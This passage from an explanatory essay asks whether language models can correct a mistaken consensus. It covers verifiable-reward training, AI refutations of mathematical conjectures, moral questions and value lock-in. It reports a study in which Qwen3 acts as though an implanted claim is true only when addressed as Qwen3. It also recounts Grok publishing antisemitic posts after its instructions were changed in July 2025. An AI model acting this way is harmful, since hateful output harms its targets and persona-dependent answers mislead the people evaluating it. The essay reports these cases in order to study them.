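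One of Wang and colleagues' false claims, that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are, could help separate the two explanations. Hardly anyone has written that 7 × 8 is the same in Lima as in Oslo, because everyone takes it for granted, so a model that rejects the claim must be relying on the rest of what it learned. The claim was in the group that proved hardest to implant, which is some evidence that consistency plays a role. A proper test would compare many pairs of false claims that the corpus directly contradicts about equally often, but that differ in how much else would have to change to fit them.

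Even if consistency does protect models from false claims, it protects them least where a real consensus is likely to be wrong. Historical errors, such as the beliefs that continents are fixed and that humans have 48 chromosomes, fitted well with most of what people knew. In this respect they resemble the golfer example more than the cubic law. Slocum and colleagues found that training installed a false claim more easily the more likely the model had considered it beforehand.

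An experiment shows that Qwen3-32B can distinguish between a claim being true and people saying that it believes the claim. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training the model on documents that said a claim was false but that Qwen3 believed it. The model then acted as if the claim were true only when its prompt identified it as Qwen3. Anyone who had questioned it only as Qwen3 would have concluded that it accepted the claim.

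### How long outdated claims survive retraining

Developers normally update a model by training a new one on a newer corpus, which still contains most of the old pages. So a model that only gave the answer found in the most documents would keep giving the old answer for some time after the answer changed, no matter how often developers retrained it.

*Dated Data* (2024), by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, measured this kind of lag. They tested which of several successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles a model predicted best. For many models, that version was older than the stated training cutoff suggested. They traced the lag partly to recent collections of web pages, which include many old copies of text. The other cause was that the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so several outdated versions of an article can remain alongside the current one.

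A model may also have learned the newer fact but still give the older one by default. Bowen Zhao and colleagues reported in *Set the Clock* (2024) that Llama 2, whose original training text ran to 2022, mostly answered questions as if the year were about 2019. A little further training to answer for 2022 made it considerably more accurate about that year. When a model gives an outdated answer, asking again with the year in the question can help show whether it has learned the newer fact.

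## Learning from proofs and experiments instead of text

Even when developers retrain a model on newer pages, its answers depend on what people have written. Developers can also train a model on tasks where a program checks whether an answer is right. A proof checker, for instance, rejects a faulty proof even if every mathematician believes the theorem.

### How a check can outvote a majority

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, training repeats three steps:

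1. The model receives a question and writes several different answers.
2. A verifier, usually an ordinary program, gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program shifts the model's parameters so that the answers that scored 1 become more probable and the others less so.

The most common version, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares each answer with the others in its batch. The strength of the push on answer *i* is

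$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the average reward in the batch, and *s* the standard deviation. Suppose a model gets a question right 1 time in 100, and that one of the 100 answers in a batch is right. The average is 0.01 and *s* is about 0.1, so the right answer gets a push of about +10 and each wrong one −0.1. If every such round doubled the odds of the right answer, they would go from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven rounds and 1,024:99 after ten. The model would then answer correctly 91% of the time. All 99 wrong answers could have been the same popular mistake, and the result would be no different.

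If every answer in the batch is wrong, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing. At the start, this would happen in about 37% of batches of 100. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance would probably not turn up in a million attempts, so training could not reinforce it. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that successes are especially scarce in domains or styles of reasoning that are new to the model.

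A model may learn to produce an answer it has never given before by becoming more reliable at each step. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step proof right 10% of the time would find the whole proof once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raised its success rate on each step to 90%, it would find the proof 35% of the time.

Verifiable rewards remove premise 3 of the argument, that the model has access to the world only through its corpus, because text is no longer the only thing that corrects the model. But this depends on where the verifier gets its answers. If it checks the model's answers against a key copied from textbooks, the model will learn the textbooks' mistakes. For example, a verifier using a physics answer key from 1900 would have rewarded answers that assumed the ether exists. A proof checker or a measuring instrument doesn't depend on opinion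 in this way.

### AlphaZero

The clearest historical case of learning without human examples is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, shogi or Go and played against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search program used these to look several moves ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guesses, so training moved the guesses towards the search's choices and the estimates towards the actual results. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. It had no human games to learn from, so it could not have inherited a human consensus about good play. (AlphaGo, which played move 37 against Lee Sedol, had started from human games.)

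Silver, who led that work, and Sutton want AI systems to learn mainly from this kind of experience. But this is easier to start in games than in most subjects, because one of two equally weak players usually wins, so even random play produces some successes to reinforce. A program that typed random symbols would almost never prove an interesting theorem. Language models therefore start from human text, which teaches them what is worth trying, and training with the verifier corrects them afterwards.

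### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If training can only reinforce answers that a model already gives, it may add no new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. For a model with success rate *p* on a problem, the chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

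$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but worse when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that all the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, and that training even left the models unable to solve some problems they could solve before.

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that, in a set of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and never solves the other 20. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves four on average and the trained model solves 54. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves all 80 and the trained model solves only 60.

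Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected in 2025 that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a short answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses will include it 63% of the time. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead regardless of the number of attempts. Also in 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues used rewards to train a model to combine pairs of text operations it already knew. The model could then combine more than two, an ability that further training by imitation did not produce. Zhao and colleagues' small models had failed at a similar task, moving a letter twice.

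*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites both sides of the dispute, which is not settled. Part of the dispute is about what counts as already present in the base model. A base model gives every possible text a probability above zero, including a correct proof of every provable theorem, so in the strictest sense training can't add anything. But an answer that appears once in 10³⁰ attempts is absent in practice. Nobody outside the companies can run the comparison on their most capable systems, because the companies don't release the base models.

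The argument about consensus doesn't depend on who is right. If a base model gives a true but unpopular answer once in a thousand attempts, and a check picks it out, the trained model will contradict the consensus and be correct, even if training only made an existing ability more reliable.

### Conjectures that models refuted

Mathematicians often have a view about whether a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, and a proof settles the matter whatever they believed. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. By rescaling the grid, Erdős reached

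$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

for a constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had refuted the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for a fixed $\delta > 0$. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. The arrangements come from algebraic number theory, which specialists knew well but had not expected to bear on this question. External mathematicians checked the proof.

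ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians* describes a general feeling that Erdős was probably right, and mathematicians had proved that most other ways of measuring distance in the plane obey the conjecture in a certain sense. Drawing examples would not have helped, because Sawin's version improves on the grid only from about 10 to the power of two million points onwards. Noga Alon of Princeton, who thinks every mathematician in the field had considered the problem, called the answer surprising. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, asked himself whether the proof improved our understanding of geometry and answered with a "moderated yes".

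This is a good counterexample to the claim that models cannot depart from a mistaken consensus. Nobody had published the answer, and Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that the prompt asked for either a proof or a disproof. Even if the model chose to attempt a disproof by chance, chance can't explain an 18-page argument that survived expert checking. OpenAI calls the system a general-purpose reasoning model and has not published its training method. Training with verifiable rewards probably contributed, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as central to the reasoning models of 2024–2026, but we can't tell how much.

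The consensus it overturned was fairly weak, because mathematicians who believe a conjecture know that it is unproved, whereas most physicists of 1890 didn't regard the ether as a guess. Overturning it also required no new observations, since the answer follows from axioms that everyone already accepted.

Two smaller refutations followed in the summer. The Jacobian conjecture, in its general form of 1939, concerns functions that move points around a space according to polynomial formulas. It states that another polynomial function can always undo the move if the Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. To check it, a reader only has to calculate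 the determinant and confirm that the function sends two different points to the same place. The two-dimensional case is still open. Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, was unimpressed because checking large numbers of polynomials is hard for people but not for machines.

The other refutation concerned a conjecture from around 1999 about sending deliveries through a network. The conjecture was that sending each delivery whole along a single route need not cost more than splitting it across several. Happy Mag's *A layman's guide to the ancient but basic maths problem* recounts how Dmitry Rybin asked GPT-5.6 Pro for a counterexample. After several failures, the model produced a network with seven points and three deliveries. The cheapest plan cost 58 with splitting and at least 60 without it, and people could check all eight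 combinations of routes by hand. The doubt about the conjecture came from Rybin, so the case is weaker evidence that models question consensus unprompted.

In all three cases, a wrong attempt did little harm because someone could detect it. Of the 20,000 contrarian claims imagined earlier, only 100 are true. With a reliable check that took little time or money, a model could propose all 20,000 and keep the 100. Better judgement would save time and money, but the model could make the discoveries without it.

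### How often this happens

Success stories don't show how many attempts failed. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, set up a fairer test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose 68 important and difficult problems from the 652 still open in his catalogue. A model could prove or disprove each statement, but had to write the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

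GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised its total to five at a cost of over $220,000:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
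| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A further 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate on those problems was probably below 2%. Having to use Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When others translated the 18-page proof about unit distances into Lean, they needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because they had to prove a deep theorem that the original could cite.

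By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source, many of them in a collection that OpenAI released on 6 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

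A computer has checked only some of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. The most famous claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed them and the advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

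After a proof passes Lean, people still have to check whether the formal statement matches the original question and whether the idea is new. SiliconANGLE (2026) made the first point about ten earlier results from August, all of which had Lean certificates. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of those ten used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found solutions already in the literature. Borrowing an idea doesn't make a proof less valid, but it does make the proof weaker evidence of what a model can discover.

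### The disputed enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of the model searched DNA databases for 21 hours, looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the copies picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One copy then found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme was not new, but claimed credit for Claude's discovery that the enzyme and the repeats belong to the same system.

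Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, he says his group had noticed the repeats more than a year earlier and had shared unpublished drafts and findings with Claude while using it for their work. Both groups had also used the same data from a 2022 experiment. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

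No one has shown that Mestre's work reached the model, and he accepts that it may be a coincidence. A patent application is another possible source. A company that Mestre had advised filed one covering the enzymes in 2023, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much its scientists steered the search. It could help to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group noticed the repeats. If that model found them too, his drafts could not be the explanation.

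Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a similar dispute over OpenAI's claim to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI has since released a proof and a Lean version, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that they establish less than the announcement suggested. Other mathematicians can check the proof without knowing where its ideas came from. Nobody has yet established what the biological system does, so it needs further experiments. Even a fully independent discovery of it would not have contradicted anything biologists believed, so it would be evidence that a model can notice a pattern but little evidence about whether it can resist a consensus.

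### Where checks run out

Someone has to decide what to check. Erdős posed the geometry problem, Bloom selected the 68, and OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "people choose the problems that matter". Shalyt and colleagues think AI systems mainly lack the ability to make this choice. Rewarding correct answers does not train that ability directly.

Most fields have no quick, easy way to check an answer. The peanut allergy trial took years, so no developer could run a new one for each of a hundred sampled answers. Even in mathematics, Terence Tao said in June 2025 that companies couldn't hire enough people to grade long written proofs for training. A month later, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary prose, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Three former medallists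 graded those proofs, but OpenAI has not explained how it scored proofs during training. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in subjects where the right answer is ambiguous. A simulator is faster than an experiment, but people build simulators from current theory, and one built in 1900 would have included the ether. ARIA's virtual worlds avoid this problem only because their designers wrote the laws that govern them.

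Training on problems with checkable answers might also improve reasoning about questions whose answers can't be checked. OpenAI expects the abilities behind its geometry result to be useful in biology and medicine, but it offers no test of this. The evidence so far is mixed. Reasoning training reduced sycophancy in one comparison of models, but extra reasoning rarely led Qwen3-32B to abandon implanted falsehoods.

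Replacing a theory also differs from proving a theorem. The program that checks Epoch AI's submissions accepts a proof only if all its axioms are permitted. Einstein's special relativity gave up an assumption about time that was basic to Newton's physics. The equivalent in Lean would be changing an axiom, which the program would reject.

Training on experiments can reward a model for changing its premises, but sometimes only after a long delay. The first planetary tables based on Copernicus's system, published in 1551, were not much more accurate than the older ones. A model rewarded for predicting where the planets appear would have received little extra reward for assuming that the earth moves until Kepler published his tables in 1627. Kepler had to take the moving earth seriously before he could write those tables.

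## Moral and political questions, where no experiment decides

Suppose someone trains a language model on everything printed in the American South up to 1840 and asks it whether slavery is wrong. Most sermons, court judgments and newspapers from that time and place defended slavery, so a model that followed corpus frequency would defend it too. We now think that answer is badly wrong. But no observation or experiment could have shown a planter that he was mistaken about slavery itself.

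According to the 1860 census, 57% of South Carolina's people were enslaved, and state law had made it a crime to teach them to read or write. The printed record therefore shows what planters, ministers and lawyers thought, and most people in the state may have thought the opposite. A federal project interviewed more than 2,300 formerly enslaved people in 1936–1938, but talkie's corpus ends in 1930.

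### What there is to track

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral claim true, and the answer affects what we can ask of a model.

Moral realists hold that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. To apply Nozick's first condition, we would need to know whether the model would still condemn slavery if slavery were not wrong. But most realists also think that basic moral truths could not have been different, so there is no situation in which to test this. We can instead change the facts that the verdict depends on. A model that condemns slavery for good reasons should give a different verdict if the labourer can leave after a year. It should also object to bonded labour for a debt that nobody could repay, even if the word "slavery" is not in the prompt.

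Constructivists hold that the true moral claims are the ones people would agree on if they reasoned in a certain way. John Rawls proposed in 1971 that we ask which rules people would choose if they did not know what place they would have in society. On this view, tracking the truth means reaching the conclusion this procedure leads to. That takes reasoning but no new observations, so a model trained on text has its best chance of tracking moral truth if constructivism is right. However, nothing can check that the model carried out the procedure properly, the way Lean can check a proof.

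A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that moral statements only express feelings. If he was right, a model that accurately describes most planters as approving of slavery misses no moral facts, because there are none. We could still criticise the planters for relying on false factual claims or for holding conflicting attitudes.

### Arguments already in the corpus

On any of these accounts, a model could look for conflicts between claims in its corpus. There were many about slavery. Aristotle defended it, but he also recorded that others thought it contrary to nature. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, asked their fellow Quakers how slavery could be consistent with treating others as we would like to be treated. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free Black astronomer and almanac maker, wrote to Thomas Jefferson and quoted the Declaration of Independence, which Jefferson had drafted while enslaving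 people.

Banneker set one widely printed claim against another, and a model could do the same. Even a corpus with no attacks on slavery would contain the Declaration of Independence and the Gospels.

However, *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024) reports that models can produce moral arguments both for and against sexist statements, because their training text contains both. A model that writes like Banneker when asked to attack slavery and like a planter when asked to defend it has not judged which of them is right.

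### How far consistency goes

Three claims in the corpus of 1840 could not all be true: that all men have a right to liberty, that "all men" includes Black people, and that slavery is permissible. People restored consistency by giving up different ones:

| | Claim given up |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Banneker, 1791 | Slavery is permissible |
| John C. Calhoun, senator for South Carolina, 1848 | All men have a right to liberty |
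| Roger Taney, chief justice of the United States, 1857 | "All men" includes Black people |

Taney even argued from consistency, writing that if the Declaration had included Black people, its authors' conduct would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent" with their principles. A model therefore can't determine from consistency alone which claim to reject, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Champ de Mars.

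But it can make some choices much harder to defend. Anyone who excluded Black people from the right to liberty had to say why, and many defenders of slavery claimed that they were less intelligent. That is a factual claim, and the almanac Banneker enclosed with his letter, for which he had calculated the positions of the sun and moon, was evidence against it. In a note probably written in 1854, Abraham Lincoln also objected to the principle that greater intelligence gives one man the right to enslave another. He argued that anyone who relies on this rule may be enslaved by the next person cleverer than he is, and that a rule based on skin colour would likewise let the next person with fairer skin enslave him.

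Few slaveholders would have accepted those consequences, but one who did would be consistent. The philosopher R. M. Hare, who based his ethics on this kind of argument, admitted in 1963 that it could not refute such a "fanatic". So a model can use consistency and better facts to answer much of the case people actually made for slavery, provided it also starts from the premise that the people affected matter.

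We could test whether a model derives its moral answers from general principles or copies them from its training text. We would remove every explicit attack on slavery from a corpus but keep the general principles. If a model trained on this corpus still condemned slavery, and a second model trained with the principles also removed did so less often, the first model would have derived its answer from the principles.

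### What models trained on old text say

No existing vintage model is well suited to that experiment. Most have cutoffs long after abolition. TimeCapsule's corpus starts in 1800, but much of it dates from after Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the British Empire. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model that has a cutoff of 1840 and reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

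The most detailed measurements come from Yakura and colleagues, who gave talkie twelve unfinished sentences on topics such as contraception, the death penalty and interracial marriage. They asked for a one-word verdict followed by a reason, and sampled 25 answers for each sentence. On ten of the twelve, talkie's usual verdict was the opposite of the one given by GPT-5.5, a modern model.

This comparison probably overstates how different the two models are. The researchers looked for contested questions and drew four of the twelve from a list of topics on which American opinion had changed most. They also made GPT-5.5 choose a side, because it had declined to do so in 94 of 300 early samples.

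It is harder to tell whether talkie's verdicts match those of its own time, because regular opinion polls began only in 1935. Talkie agreed with the majority on five of the eight questions that have early polls. Random guessing would match the majority on at least five 36% of the time.

People who talked to talkie noticed that its answers supported equality in the abstract but not in judgements about particular groups. Some pointed out this inconsistency to the model, as Banneker did with Jefferson. It would be useful to measure how often talkie resolves the conflict by giving up the judgement and how often by giving up the principle.

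Post-training complicates any such measurement, because Claude judged talkie's answers during that stage and may have favored verdicts closer to its own. Luo and colleagues kept modern wording out of TypewriterLM's post-training. Fifteen of their example dialogues use speeches from parliamentary debates of 1853–1864 as the model's replies. Using these speeches keeps out the values of 2026 but gives extra weight to those of Victorian members of Parliament.

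### Extrapolating moral change

If values have changed in a regular way, a model might be able to predict how they will change next. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests of this ability, *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and further trained two sizes of Llama 3 on each century's text, producing 18 models to represent people of those times. They used each model's answers to 5,104 questions to score it on 19 scales, such as how much weight it gives to loyalty or fairness.

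An AI agent then moved through history one century at a time, learning from the stand-ins' preferences. One test measured how similar its values were to those of the stand-ins, with more weight on later centuries. Some agents only adopted the preferences of the current century. Others extended the trend, for instance along a straight line:

$$\tilde\omega_{n+1}=2\omega_n-\omega_{n-1}$$

Here $\omega_n$ is the strength of a preference in century *n*. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the agent would aim for 0.7 next.

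Extrapolation did not clearly help. An agent that only followed current preferences had the best score on this test, 31.7, while the best extrapolating agent scored 31.3. With a different training method, extrapolation scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins reflected historical changes in values only to a limited extent, which is unsurprising because Llama 3 had already learned modern values.

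A more basic objection is that the test counts similarity to later values as progress. Ships carried about 1.9 million people from Africa into slavery in the seventeenth century and about 6.5 million in the eighteenth. An agent that extrapolated this trend in 1750 would have prepared for a world with more slavery. The researchers deliberately made no assumption about which direction is better, so their tests can measure whether a model anticipates a future consensus but not whether that consensus is right.

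### Feedback between models and their users

Models can also influence the values they learn from. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to talk to talkie or GPT-5.5, typically for 22 minutes. Beforehand, both groups rated people a century ago as more moral than people today, a bias called the illusion of moral decline. Talking to talkie shrank this gap by 0.79 points more on a seven-point scale than talking to GPT-5.5 did. Participants changed their view of the past but showed little sign of reconsidering their own values. The researchers measured the change only minutes after the conversation, and participants knew which kind of model they had talked to.

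*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs in the next round of training. This loop could leave a group stuck on a false belief.

In their mathematical version, one model and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making new measurements and also consults the model, which learns from all the users. The users treat the model as an independent source, although its view already contains their own. If the model gives each user's stated belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and users give the model's a weight of $\lambda_2$, the group is certain to miss the truth when

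$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.2. The left side is then 4, so each time a belief passes from the users to the model and back, its apparent support is multiplied by four. New measurements add support only at a steady rate and are soon outweighed. With weights of 0.05, the left side is 0.25, so the repeated support shrinks with each pass and the group finds the right answer.

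Whether having millions of users makes the condition easy to meet depends on how the model combines their beliefs. If it averages them, each user's weight shrinks to 1/(*N* − 1), and the group gets stuck only if $\lambda_2$ is above 1, meaning that people trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust may fall as groups grow. They also mention sources of correction that the equations leave out, such as fact-checking and model training that doesn't rely on human opinion. On moral questions, there may be no number to estimate, and nobody makes the independent measurements that correct the group's beliefs when trust is low.

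They also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano. The copies were given opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could see all their opinions. On each of four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. But the copies were told how much to trust the authority and received no outside evidence, so the result only weakly supports a claim about people.

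Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT. They extracted concepts related to morality, politics or religion from people's messages and measured how varied those concepts were. Over the year, the variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

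Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, and they don't know why the drops occurred. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor guide to what they believe, since a thousand people could all ask about abortion and hold very different views on it.

### What developers tell models to do

Developers must decide how a model should answer when evidence and prevailing opinion differ. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says that truth-seeking can require disagreeing with experts. It asks Claude to state clear evidence plainly, but by default to keep its own opinions to itself on questions where informed people disagree because of their values, such as abortion. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI also asks for evidence-based answers on factual matters, without false neutrality. On contested questions, it tells models to describe the significant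 views fairly and account for how much support each has.

Both companies use the shape of the earth as an example of a clear fact. That is an easy case, because the evidence and the experts agree.

OpenAI's rule, applied in Charleston in 1840, would have given most attention to the defence of slavery. The Model Spec also refers models to established human rights frameworks, which would help today, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not adopted until 1948. Anthropic allows Claude to reach controversial moral conclusions when thinking a question through, but wants its actions to stay conventional. It tells Claude to treat a serious conflict with values most people share as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

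That is sensible advice if most surprising moral arguments are bad, and it would have stopped a model from acting on many terrible ideas. It might also have stopped a model in Charleston from acting on arguments for abolition. Much would depend on whether the model took the shared value to be respect for property or opposition to exploitation, which Anthropic lists among such values.

### Grok in June and July 2025

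Elon Musk's company xAI promoted its chatbot Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". Musk complained that Grok was repeating what established media said and that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much garbage. His concern about the data is reasonable, since corpora do contain errors. In June 2025, The Decoder reported, he announced that a new version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result.

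He also asked users of X, his social network, to send in training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found many false claims among the replies, including that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Most claims that contradict expert consensus are false, so a request for them will collect many errors unless someone can sort the true from the false.

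Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's standing instructions, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok published antisemitic posts, including one that recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with supposed anti-white hatred. xAI removed posts and took Grok offline for a time.

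We can't be sure which change caused this. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users. xAI later apologised and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts on X. The plan to rewrite the corpus probably didn't cause it, because Grok's own posts came from Grok 3 and Musk introduced its successor the next day.

The case therefore supports only the conclusion that telling a model to depart from consensus can make it do so more often, but doesn't give it the ability to recognize which departures are correct. xAI's condition that claims be well substantiated was a good one, and Grok would have needed that ability to follow it.

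Rewriting the corpus would require the same ability. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims in a corpus are true and the rewriting model judges each one correctly 90% of the time. It would correct 45 of the 50 errors but replace 95 true claims with false ones, doubling the number of errors to 100. A more accurate model could improve the corpus, but any mistake it made would appear throughout the corpus, with no dissenting text left to argue from. A model that had learned the views of Charleston in 1840 might have deleted Banneker's letter as an error.
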